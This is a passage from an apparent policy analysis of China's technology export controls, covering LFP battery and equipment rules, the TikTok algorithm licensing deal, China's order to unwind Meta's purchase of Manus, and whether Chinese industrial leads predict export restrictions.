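- **Anode materials:** artificial graphite, alone or mixed with natural graphite, and three processes for making graphite anodes.
- **Equipment:** machines that wind, stack, fill and test cells, kilns and mills for cathode powder, and furnaces and coating equipment for graphite.

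The LFP threshold is lower than in July, so the October controls would also cover shipments of slightly older powder. They don't specify a test pressure, which leaves room for argument about a powder near the limit. MOFCOM seems to have expected this problem. An exporter whose goods fall just short of a threshold must declare that they are not controlled and state the exact measurements. If customs officers doubt the figures, they can hold the shipment until they are satisfied.

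The equipment controls would affect the widest range of foreign battery makers, because they set no performance threshold for many of the machines. A cell-stacking machine would need a licence whether its buyer makes advanced batteries or cheap ones. A foreign company can avoid the controls in the July entry by using an older material, but it could avoid the equipment controls only by buying from another country.

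The controls have never been in force. They were due to start on 8 November 2025, but MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025) suspended them on 7 November, along with the October rare-earth measures. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that the two-month extension of the suspension announced in November 2026 also covers lithium battery technology.

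Under separate rules, exporters of high-purity graphite have needed a licence since December 2023. A year later China ordered stricter checks on who in the United States was buying graphite and why. The suspension of those checks now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Neither suspension covered the July 2025 catalogue entry, which still applies.

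### Chinese plants abroad

Lopal, a Nanjing chemicals company, shows how a cathode maker can expand abroad under the July entry. Its Indonesian factory was the first large LFP cathode plant outside China, according to *9万吨磷酸铁锂项目开工!* (2025) in the trade publication 动力电池ZM. The first phase, which can make 30,000 tonnes a year, began shipping in January 2025. Construction of another 90,000 tonnes of capacity began on 2 February, the day after the consultation on the draft closed. Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund and its partners had agreed to invest $200 million. By then Lopal's customers included South Korea's LG Energy Solution, which had raised its order from 160,000 to 260,000 tonnes.

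Moving a process to a subsidiary abroad counts as a technology export, so Lopal would need a licence to start using methods from China to make powder above the threshold in Indonesia. But the catalogue did not cover methods that had already reached Indonesia by 15 July 2025.

Lopal has continued to invest since the controls took effect. In June 2026 it announced a $160 million plan to add another 120,000 tonnes of capacity in Indonesia. Yicai's *China's Lopal Plans USD160 Million Indonesia Expansion* (2026) says the new lines will make second- and third-generation LFP. This is consistent with the threshold working as designed, to let older grades go abroad and keep the newest in China. Lopal could also have chosen these grades for commercial reasons, because batteries for grid storage don't need the densest powder.

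### Licensing deals with foreign companies

The best-known licensing deal is between Ford and CATL, the world's largest battery maker. Ford announced in February 2023 that it would build and own an LFP battery plant in Michigan. CATL would supply the technology and help set up and run the plant. Some CATL staff would stay permanently because, as a Ford executive told Fortune (2023), "we need their help". Such help can itself count as a technology export.

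When the July controls appeared, Ford declined to say how they would affect the plant, but they did not stop it. According to Battery-News' *Ford-CATL Battery Project in Michigan Begins Production*, the plant was finished in June 2026, and its first cells had gone through full-scale process testing by mid-month. Ford planned to deliver the first car batteries later that year. It has also extended the partnership and will convert another factory to make grid storage with CATL's technology.

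It isn't clear whether CATL needed a licence for any of this. The announcement of the July revision contains no exemption for existing contracts, but the listed technology is for making cathode powder, and Ford's plant makes the cells that contain it. The plant had signed a supply agreement in January 2025 with the Lopal subsidiary that runs the Indonesian factory. If the plant buys all its cathode powder, CATL can teach Ford how to build cells without transferring restricted technology.

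American politics did more visible damage to the project. Ford paused construction in 2023 under political pressure, then cut the planned investment from $3.5 billion to $2 billion and the capacity from 35 to 20 gigawatt-hours a year. Caixin's *Ford's CATL Battery Plant Up and Running* (2026) says policy changes under the Trump administration forced Ford to downsize. In June 2025, a month before the Chinese controls took effect, Huang and Chen's *Ford-CATL battery deal faces US political pushback* reported that another Chinese battery maker, Gotion, had stopped building its American plant because of local opposition and political pressure.

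CATL and the carmaker Stellantis agreed in December 2024 to build an LFP battery plant in Spain, with production planned to start by the end of 2026. CATL was still expanding in Europe in 2026, according to Outlook Business, with plants in Germany, Hungary and Spain.

The clearest sign of harm comes from India, where Reliance Industries, the country's largest private conglomerate, wanted to license LFP cell technology from the Chinese company Hithium. Sachdev reported in *Reliance halts cell-making plans after failed bid for China tech* (Bloomberg, January 2026) that Hithium had withdrawn from the talks amid China's curbs on technology transfers. Reliance had looked at Japanese, European and South Korean technology but found it much more expensive, so the company paused its plans to make cells and turned to assembling storage systems instead. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a Reliance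 spokesperson denied that the company's plans had changed.

Neither set of controls fully explains why Hithium withdrew. The July controls cover cathode materials, while the talks were about cells. The October controls cover cell technology, but only for cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, well above what LFP cells store, and they were suspended at the time. Perhaps the deal also included cathode production. Hithium may have expected officials to object, or officials may have discouraged the deal informally. In any of these cases, the controls or the policy behind them could have stopped a transfer without a formal refusal.

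The October controls also affected Reliance before they were due to take effect. According to Outlook Business, the company sent hundreds of executives and engineers to China to get battery machinery built, cleared through customs and shipped before the controls began. They had just over a month. The suspension later removed the deadline, but Reliance still lacked a partner to supply the technology. By 2026 it was negotiating to buy components from CATL. If it assembles Chinese cells, Chinese manufacturers will have kept both the know-how and the sales.

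There seems to be no public count of licences granted, delayed or refused for the battery and lithium technologies. Companies apply to provincial commerce departments, so the decisions are spread across the country. Even complete figures would miss cases like Reliance's if the Chinese company gave up before applying. The July controls did not stop Chinese battery firms from working abroad, but the projects that went ahead don't show how often officials approved the export of a listed technology, because both Lopal's older grades and Ford's cells may have needed no licence.

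## How were the rules applied to TikTok and Manus?

Before October 2026 the catalogue had no entry for model weights, but the catalogue came up in two disputes over AI software. In August 2020 the ministries restricted exports of recommendation algorithms while the United States was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok. More than five years later TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up majority control of part of its American operations, but it reportedly licensed the algorithm instead of selling it. The second dispute was over Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. In April 2026 China used its foreign investment rules to order the companies to undo the sale, after also considering its export rules.

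### The recommendation entry of August 2020

ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. The Trump administration reviewed the purchase retroactively and in August 2020 ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American assets and user data, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by Chambers. The bidders included Microsoft and Oracle, according to Gulf News' *China late on Friday revised a list of technologies*. Much of what they hoped to buy was the software that predicts which video will hold each person's attention next, based on what they have already watched. A buyer without that software would have had TikTok's name and users but would have had to build a replacement.

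On 28 August the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they added 23 technologies to the restricted list and changed the terms of 21 others. One of the changed entries, information processing, gained five AI items. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* (2020) translates them as speech synthesis, AI interactive interfaces, speech evaluation, intelligent grading of exams, and "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis".

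The ministries gave examples for the first four items but published only that phrase for the recommendation item. The item has no performance threshold like those in the 2025 battery entry, so as written it covers a small shopping site's product suggestions as well as TikTok's video feed.

The ministries did not name TikTok. The state news agency Xinhua linked the rules to it the next day by interviewing Cui Fan, a professor of trade at a Beijing university, who said ByteDance would need a licence to export the technology. CSET took Xinhua's choice to quote an academic rather than an official as a sign that the leadership wanted to keep the option of allowing the sale.

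### How the entry changed the bargaining

The revision gave Beijing a say in a sale that Washington had ordered. Because the technology was restricted rather than prohibited, Chinese officials could still approve a deal they liked. Under the licensing rules, ByteDance could not begin substantive negotiations over the algorithm until officials had agreed to the export in principle.

The 2020 sale never went through, though the entry was only one obstacle. American courts blocked the Trump administration's attempts to ban the app, and President Biden revoked the order behind them in 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or leave the market. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his officials negotiated with China.

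The two governments reached a framework agreement in Madrid in September 2025. CGTN (2025) reported that Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said it included a licence to use the algorithm. Wang added that the Chinese government would examine and approve the technology exports involved. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of academics who study internet policy, cited a Financial Times report in which an Asian investor described a licensing deal as Beijing's bottom line. The group thought one of China's main gains from the agreement was a chance to demonstrate its new export controls. The same trade talks covered tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths, so Beijing could trade its consent on TikTok for something else.

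### What happened to the algorithm

The deal closed in January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from one of the investors, describes a majority American-owned joint venture that protects American users' data, moderates content and is responsible for the recommendation algorithm. Silver Lake, Oracle and the investment firm MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9%. TikTok's existing American companies kept advertising and e-commerce.

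The press release doesn't mention who owns the algorithm. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) cites a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, said ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. Legis1, a site that covers the US Congress, also describes ByteDance as the owner. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it on Oracle's servers. Retraining changes the numbers the system has learned from people's behaviour, but the underlying design can stay the same. ByteDance therefore seems to have kept the original technology and given the Americans a working copy, with the right to adapt it.

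Trivium China, a research firm, concluded that ByteDance had given up little. Fortune (2026) found that the arrangement looked a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

Sources disagree on how much the venture still depends on ByteDance. The 2024 law bars cooperation with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm, and the Washington think tank FDD (2026) argued that this exposed the venture to legal challenge. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) advised the White House in July that the venture works independently and has revised the algorithm. Investors in rival companies had earlier claimed in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that a deep "operational relationship" continues. Outsiders have little information for judging these claims, and in May Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that the venture had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards.

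It is also unclear how China approved the export. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025), an opinion piece, reported in December that the Chinese government had approved the deal. But MOFCOM does not seem to have announced a licence for the algorithm, and Beijing may have consented in the trade talks without requiring ByteDance to follow the usual procedure.

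### A looser rule for AI interfaces

The ministries soon began to relax another of the 2020 AI items. The original item on AI interactive interfaces covered speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice wake-up and "interactive understanding technology" in any language. On 30 December 2022 the ministries proposed to limit it to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages, according to the law firm Akin's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs* (2022). Chinese companies correctly read the change as a narrowing. A developer of an English voice assistant would no longer need a licence under this item, but a developer of the same product for Tibetan or Uyghur still would.

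The current catalogue similarly controls speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interface technology only if it is designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, according to Chambers.

The proposal came a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, as chatbots were becoming important. Officials could perhaps have stretched "interactive understanding technology" to cover a chatbot, but the narrower wording made that harder. The ministries left the recommendation item in place, and it was still there when Meta bought Manus.

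### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding, using language models and other tools. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. When the company released Manus by invitation in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models had impressed the industry that winter. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* describes an unresolved debate over whether Manus was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of other companies' models.

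In spring 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark. Since January, American rules had restricted investment in Chinese AI companies. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says such rules lead investors to press start-ups to leave China. By mid-year Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and was closing its Chinese operations. In December it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

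Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025 and said it would build Manus's agents into its own products. It did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that put it at more than $2 billion.

Ten days later, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry would assess whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology import and export, and outbound investment, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The Financial Times reported that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta. Cui Fan, the professor who had linked the 2020 entry to TikTok, had already called for an investigation on those grounds.

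In March the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised two Manus executives not to leave China. MOFCOM said it was unaware of this.

### The order to undo the sale

On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a one-sentence decision on the acquisition of Manus. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the commission's office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it "in accordance with laws and regulations". The decision gave no reasons and cited no particular law. Under the Foreign Investment Law, the companies could not appeal.

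Lawyers inferred the legal basis from the office that issued the decision. That office administers the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021, which let the government stop investments that threaten national security. The Measures cover direct and indirect investments in sectors such as important information technology and "key technologies". Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that an investor can have control with less than half of the shares if it materially influences the target's business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

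The commission prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", even though an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one does not look like an investment in China. Chambers takes the word "project" to include the research and the team that had begun in Beijing. On this reading, moving the company's registration to Singapore did not end China's authority over what the company's engineers had built in China. The decision itself does not give this explanation.

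The catalogue would have been a poor tool for this purpose. Morgan Lewis points out that it had no entry for AI agents, language models or generative AI, and that the recommendation item did not neatly fit software that plans tasks and uses tools. Even a suitable entry would not have been enough. The law firm O'Melveny argues in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) that export controls don't allow the government to reverse a change of ownership, whereas the investment rules do. Officials would also have had to show that Manus broke the rules when it moved to Singapore in 2025, because the catalogue does not cover a later transfer from there to California.

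Zhou gives technology exports more weight, listing them first among the concerns that probably led to the decision, ahead of data transfers and the attempt to escape regulation by relocating. But Zhou writes only that a transfer would have needed approval to the extent that Manus's technology was on the list, and MOFCOM never announced that it was. Officials named the export rules as one of several grounds they would examine, and nothing public suggests that those rules decided the case. Since October 2026, the interim registration rules have expressly covered a change of control over a listed technology in China, which narrows the gap in coverage.

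### Undoing a finished deal

Meta had completed the purchase four months before the order and already absorbed Manus staff. China had no direct power over a company in Singapore or its buyer in California, but Morgan Lewis notes that China could pressure both through Meta's business interests in China and the founders' personal ties there. China would have had less leverage over a founder with no family in China who sold to a company with no business there.

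In June, Manus's early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that it was independent again under its founders by early September.

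Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would still serve millions of people around the world, with their data stored in the United States and Singapore. It had to delete what certain users had generated since Meta took over, but let them back it up first. Those users lost access for two days.

### Ownership and use

In both cases China intervened when a foreign buyer was about to acquire, or had just acquired, technology developed in China. ByteDance had run its recommendation system abroad for years before China responded to the 2020 sale with a rule covering the system. Manus served foreign customers from the start, and Beijing publicly objected only after Meta bought the company. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the order did not prohibit AI companies from going abroad.

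But China accepted the TikTok deal even though it also changed who was in control. American investors now hold most of the company that runs the algorithm, while ByteDance reportedly still owns the technology and collects a fee. Meta's purchase left no such Chinese stake in Manus. Beijing seems to have cared more about keeping ownership of the technology than about who operated it, although two cases are weak evidence of a general rule.

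The concern about ownership can also extend to investments far smaller than a takeover. In the weeks around the Manus decision, Chinese agencies told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). ByteDance faced similar limits.

The other half of the pattern, that foreigners could keep using the products, is better supported. The serious threat to TikTok's American users came from the US government, and the app went offline for several hours in January 2025 because of the American law. The Manus order did harm at least one foreign user, Meta, which lost the chance to build Manus into its own services.

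In July 2026, Chinese officials began to consider a control that did not depend on a sale. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) describes proposals to tighten oversight of foreign acquisitions in fields such as AI agents, and to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models. Overseas customers could still have used those models online. TikTok and Manus had always run on their companies' servers, so neither dispute had tested what Beijing would do about technology that users could download and keep.

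## Does a Chinese lead predict an export control?

Beijing restricts exports of know-how in rare earths and batteries, where Chinese firms lead the world, but a Chinese lead is a poor predictor of such controls in other technologies. The catalogue has no entry for electric cars, telecoms networks or high-speed trains, where China also leads, yet it has entries for machine tools and aircraft engines, where China is behind. China's lead in solar power has hardly changed since 2022, but the ministries proposed a control that year, dropped it in 2023 and proposed a broader set in 2026. A lead gives Beijing something worth withholding, but other factors seem to decide whether and when it restricts exports.

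### Leads and controls compared

A country leads here if its firms have the largest share of the world market or, where there is hardly a market yet, if its researchers are ahead. The dates are approximate.

| Technology | Did China lead, and since when? | Was export restricted? | System | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth separation | Yes, since the 1990s | Prohibited in 2008 | Catalogue | China was starting to limit rare-earth exports |
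| Rare-earth magnets | Yes, since the 2000s | Know-how explicitly prohibited in 2023; licences for some magnets from April 2025 | Catalogue; dual-use | US chip controls, then a tariff dispute |
| Iron-phosphate battery cathodes | Yes, since the 2010s | Best grades restricted in July 2025 | Catalogue | Foreign carmakers were licensing Chinese methods |
| Solar wafers | Yes, since about 2010 | Proposed in 2022, dropped in 2023 | Catalogue | The US and India were subsidising their own factories |
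| Advanced solar cells | Yes for silicon, contested for perovskite | Proposed in October 2026 | Catalogue | Price war among Chinese makers |
| Lidar (laser sensors) | Yes for cars, since about 2022 | High-performance types restricted in 2023 | Catalogue | American concern about Chinese sensors |
| Small drones | Yes, since the mid-2010s | Know-how restricted in 2020, some drones in 2023, exports to the US tightened in 2026 | Both | War in Ukraine; US limits on Chinese drones |
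| Recommendation algorithms | Disputed | Restricted in 2020 | Catalogue | Forced sale of TikTok |
| Electric cars | Yes, since the early 2020s | No, apart from some components | None | Foreign tariffs; Chinese factories abroad |
| Telecoms networks | Yes, since the mid-2010s | No entry for 5G networks | None | US campaign against Huawei |
| High-speed rail | Yes, since the 2010s | No | None | China was promoting rail exports |
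| High-end machine tools | No | Restricted in 2020 | Catalogue | US limits on technology for China |
| Aircraft-engine cores | No | Prohibited since at least 2008 | Catalogue | Military uses |
| Gene editing of human embryos | No | Prohibited in 2023 | Catalogue | Birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018 |

Whether electric cars count as an uncontrolled lead depends on what the category includes. A Chinese carmaker needs no licence to teach a foreign partner to assemble cars, but it does need one to export the best methods for making LFP cathodes, and China bans the export of methods for making motor magnets. The government also restricts technology informally. In 2024 MOFCOM reportedly advised carmakers to keep their most advanced technology at home and send kits abroad for assembly. Even so, China wants the industry to expand. In 2026 Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reported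 an assurance that new rules touching on technology and data were not meant to stop electric-car companies from expanding abroad.

Telecoms is a clearer exception. Huawei was already the largest maker of network equipment when the United States restricted its access to American suppliers in 2019. That September its founder, Ren Zhengfei, offered to sell a Western company a licence to all its 5G technology, including the source code and production methods. No company accepted. China still had a lead to protect and a reason to retaliate when the ministries revised the catalogue in August 2020, but they added no entry for 5G networks.

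Chinese train makers learned to build high-speed trains from Japanese and European partners in the 2000s, and China now has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined. It has used the know-how to win orders. Its bid against Japan to build Indonesia's Jakarta–Bandung line, which opened in 2023, included technology transfer. Customers for trains and telecoms networks can also buy from companies such as Siemens, Hitachi, Ericsson and Nokia, so withholding the know-how would have lost Chinese firms sales without depriving anyone of the technology.

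China's export controls on technologies in which it does not lead are mostly older. The 2023 catalogue from China's Ministry of Commerce prohibits exporting the technology for designing and making the core of an aircraft's gas-turbine engine, although China's C919 airliner uses engines from an American-French joint venture. Of the catalogue's 24 prohibited technologies, 23 have item numbers dating from 2008. They range from satellite encryption to fireworks and calligraphy paper. Some are military secrets and others are old crafts, so they are poor evidence of how Beijing treats leads that Chinese industry has gained since then.

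### What changed in 2023

The catalogue grew in 2020, but the 2023 revision cut it from 164 entries to 134 even as Chinese industry advanced. This suggests that the catalogue does not simply follow China's leads. According to Covington, the ministries deleted six prohibited technologies and 28 restricted ones, and added one prohibited technology and three restricted ones.

The deletions included methods for making plant growth regulators, medical diagnostic equipment, and software that picks out and recognises targets. MOFCOM's December 2022 draft still restricted the technology for making the main magnets of MRI scanners with a field of at least 0.6 tesla, but the final text has no such entry. Most hospital scanners use 1.5 or 3 tesla, and Western firms led the market. Dropping the entry is therefore consistent with China restricting technologies in which it leads.

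The four additions have little in common. One covers the use of crop hybrids and the genetic material of rare Chinese species. Another covers machines that empty four railway wagons at a time or load ships at more than 10,000 tonnes an hour. Chinese firms are among the leaders in that field. A third bans certain kinds of human gene editing.

The fourth is lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Many driver-assistance systems use it, and the Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense were becoming the main suppliers to carmakers. As their lead would predict, the 2022 draft restricted "vehicle-mounted" lidar, with no performance threshold. The final entry drops the reference to vehicles and covers systems that meet any one of six conditions. These include a range of more than 2 kilometres and an angular resolution finer than 20 microradians, which is enough to distinguish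 two points 4 centimetres apart at that distance. A car's lidar usually has a range of a few hundred metres and a resolution dozens of times coarser. The ministries had moved the restriction from the product in which Chinese firms led to equipment better suited to surveying and military use.

China Briefing's *China's Catalogue for Prohibited and Restricted Export Technologies*, an article by a consultancy for foreign investors, interprets the 2023 revision as further liberalisation on the whole, but sees the stricter treatment of rare earths as a possible reaction to American policy. That seems fair, because only four of the seven additions in the draft reached the final text, and solar was among those dropped.

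### Solar power

To make a solar panel, manufacturers purify silicon into polysilicon, form it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and join the cells. By 2022 Chinese firms had more than 80% of world capacity at each stage, and over 95% for wafers.

The December 2022 draft restricted three kinds of wafer technology: large wafers, which lower the cost of each watt; black silicon, whose etched surface reflects less light; and very efficient methods of casting ingots. The timing made commercial sense, because the United States had passed generous subsidies for solar factories in August, India was subsidizing its own, and both needed wafers. But the entry was gone by December 2023, and the ministries don't seem to have explained why. Chinese solar companies were building factories in Southeast Asia and the United States to avoid tariffs, and would have needed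 licences to use their methods there. Large wafers had also become standard in the industry, which left less to protect.

The October 2026 draft covered solar again, with 12 entries. *China proposes ban on exports of perovskite, tandem solar manufacturing technology* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the ministries would prohibit some methods for making high-efficiency perovskite and tandem products, and restrict advanced methods for polysilicon, wafers and silicon cells. Perovskites are crystals that absorb light well and are cheap to deposit in thin layers. A tandem cell usually places one on top of silicon, so each material captures a different part of the spectrum. *Beyond Solar Panels* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) adds that the bans would cover some thin wafers and large-scale fluidised-bed production of polysilicon, which grows silicon granules in a stream of gas and uses less electricity than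 the usual process.

The draft does not restrict mature methods. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that silicon methods need a licence only if they meet thresholds for capacity, size or process. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), an unnamed solar executive says the government has not restricted mature manufacturing technology and equipment. A Chinese firm could therefore still equip an ordinary panel factory abroad. But the restrictions could affect new competitors. *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that India Ratings, a credit-rating agency, expects delays or higher costs for Indian companies that are adding ingot and wafer plants.

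The draft is strictest on perovskite cells, where China's lead is least certain. Global Times, a state newspaper, credits Chinese companies with a global lead in these cells, but the British company Oxford PV began selling perovskite tandem panels in 2024. Officials justify the solar entries by the growing use of solar power in aerospace and defence, according to *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That reason is plausible for light, efficient cells that could power satellites, but less so for a cheaper way of making polysilicon.

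Chinese firms dominated the industry in 2022, 2023 and 2026, so their lead can't explain why the ministries changed course twice. But the industry's finances had worsened by 2026, because Chinese firms had built far too many factories and the resulting price war had caused heavy losses.

### Retaliation against Washington

Retaliation explains the timing of many dual-use controls better than a Chinese lead does. China had dominated rare earths for decades before it required licences for seven of them in April 2025, and it still dominated them that November, when it suspended the October controls. Suspending a control during negotiations makes sense if the control is a bargaining tool, but does little to protect a lead.

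China has explicitly linked some of its export controls to American measures. In June 2026 MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use items to ten American entities, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, after Washington expanded a military blacklist (Caixin's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to 10 U.S. Entities* (2026)). On 5 August MOFCOM tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, saying it had no choice but to retaliate for American limits on Chinese equipment and a new import ban on 43 Chinese companies, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026).

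Cui Fan, the trade professor who commented on TikTok and Manus, argued in detail that China's October 2025 announcements were retaliation. In Geopolitechs' translation, *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui counts about 20 new American restrictions in the weeks after the two governments met in Madrid in mid-September. The most important came on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by companies already on its lists. Cui estimates that this raised the number of affected Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. China's Announcement 61, issued ten days later, contained a similar ownership rule. Cui therefore calls the Chinese measures reciprocal, and also restrained, because China controls about 900 items and the United States controls more than 3,000.

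An American critic whom Cui quotes disagreed, arguing that to match the Chinese rule, Washington would have to require a licence for every sale worldwide of a chip made with American technology. Cui also sits on an expert group that advises MOFCOM, and wrote to defend the ministry's policy.

An American official had complained that China could not have written such complex rules in two weeks, and Cui conceded that China had been preparing for years to apply its export controls abroad. The Communist Party called for laws that apply abroad in 2019, and the 2020 Export Control Law and the 2024 regulations provided the legal powers. Announcement 62 also served a technical purpose by putting rare-earth know-how under dual-use controls, which cover handing technology to a foreigner inside China. The catalogue applies only when technology crosses the border. The American rule may explain why China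 acted on 9 October, but it does not explain why China already had the measures ready.

The catalogue is too slow to be a good means of retaliation. The 2023 and 2025 revisions each took more than six months. The ministries also proposed the battery controls shortly before President Trump returned to office and the tariff dispute began. Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* argues that Beijing chooses targets for retaliation by how much other countries need the item, but uses the catalogue to keep its industries competitive. Exceptions include the August 2020 entry on recommendation technology, which came three weeks after Trump's first order against TikTok.

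### Deals, profits and misuse

The TikTok sale explains the catalogue's entry on recommendation technology better than a technological lead does. American companies such as YouTube and Meta also had strong recommendation systems, and the ministries set no threshold to single out the best Chinese ones. Controlling the technology became urgent because a foreign buyer was about to get it. A pending sale explains few other entries, though, and the Manus case showed that China can block a deal without using the catalogue.

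A wish to protect profits at home would explain why the solar proposal came back. A foreign factory built with Chinese methods adds to the world's excess capacity and takes orders from factories in China. The government has acted on export prices too. *China's April Export VAT Rebate Overhaul* (2026), an article by the freight company Mighty Shipping, says China ended tax rebates on exports of 249 solar and other products on 1 April 2026 and will end them for 22 battery products in January 2027. Without the rebate, exporters have less room to undercut each other abroad. In 2022, many solar firms were still making good profits, which may be why the ministries were willing to drop the first proposal.

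The evidence for this is circumstantial. It is also weakened by the draft's failure to restrict mature methods, which a new competitor in India or the United States could use to add capacity soonest. The ministries may care more about keeping the next generation of battery cells in China than about current prices.

Fear of misuse can justify a control whether or not China leads. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui caused an international scandal by announcing the birth of gene-edited twins. The 2022 draft would have prohibited exports of human cloning technology and the main gene-editing tools for use on people, including CRISPR, which scientists in the United States and Europe did most to develop. The final text limits the ban to editing embryos, eggs and sperm where it is "ethically controversial and can produce great harm".

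The October 2026 draft mixes such concerns with commercial ones. According to Yicai Global, it would prohibit exporting methods for genetically modifying pathogens, or for enhancing them by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cell cultures. It would also ban companies from selling their own gene therapy platforms, but let them license the platforms abroad. The pathogen ban is easiest to understand as a safety measure, while the gene therapy rule would keep ownership in China and still let companies earn licence fees.

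Official reasons are a poor guide to which motive mattered most, because the Chinese government has a legal incentive to cite security whatever its motive. China lost a World Trade Organization case over its rare-earth export quotas in 2014, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that Beijing learned from the defeat to present trade restrictions as security rules.

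### How much the cases can support

Fourteen hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. Controls get more news coverage than uncontrolled leads, so any such collection will tend to overstate the link. But some controlled leads also get little attention, such as ultra-high-voltage power lines and automated container ports. China is a world leader in both, and the catalogue restricts technology for them. Adding these cases would make the rule look stronger, while adding wind turbines and home appliances would make it look weaker.

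The delays also make the rule hard to disprove. China led in magnets for well over a decade before the ministries named them in the catalogue. If a control can come at any time after the lead, the lack of one on high-speed rail so far is hardly evidence against the rule.

In these cases, where a catalogue entry seems to have a commercial aim, Chinese firms usually led already. But most of the leads went without a control for years, and some still do, so a lead alone is weak evidence that a control will follow.

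### Three tests for a listing

Some Chinese researchers also think that a lead is not enough. In March 2026 Peng Xianke, of an institute for engineering strategy, and colleagues published a method for choosing which technologies to restrict in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. They call China's management of the catalogue "weak". In Trivium China's summary, the system is opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. The researchers propose three tests, partly modelled on American practice, and a technology would have to pass all of them:

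1. Necessity: the technology is strategically important to China, and China leads the world in it.
2. Feasibility: it is mature enough to control, and foreign buyers can't easily get it elsewhere.
3. Impact: the cost to China in lost innovation, jobs and trade is acceptable.

The three tests fit the cases better than a Chinese lead alone does. High-speed rail and telecoms networks pass the first test but fail the second, because foreign suppliers exist. Controls on electric-car technology could fail the third, since Chinese carmakers need to take their methods abroad to build factories in markets protected by tariffs. Rare-earth separation and LFP cathodes come closer to passing all three. The proposed perovskite ban fits poorly, because the technology is barely on the market and China has foreign rivals. However, the researchers wrote the tests after most of these decisions, and there is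 no evidence that the ministries used anything like them.

The third test matters because a control can hurt the firms it is meant to protect. Li, Wang and colleagues studied the 2008 revision of the catalogue by comparing affected and unaffected Chinese companies before and after it. They found that the restrictions cut trade credit, which lets a company pay its suppliers later, by about 44% relative to the average firm in their sample. The effect was larger for companies already at high financial risk.

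The researchers also tried out their method by combining existing technology lists, patent data and expert reviews, including more than 215,000 patent records in advanced materials alone, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). They listed 63 technologies in which China leads or is competing for the lead, and sorted them into candidates for early restriction, technologies to watch and a reserve. But they lacked the time and data to check whether buyers had alternatives or how much the controls would hurt China. The trial therefore left out half of the second test and all of the third, which are the parts that would distinguish high-speed rail from rare earths.

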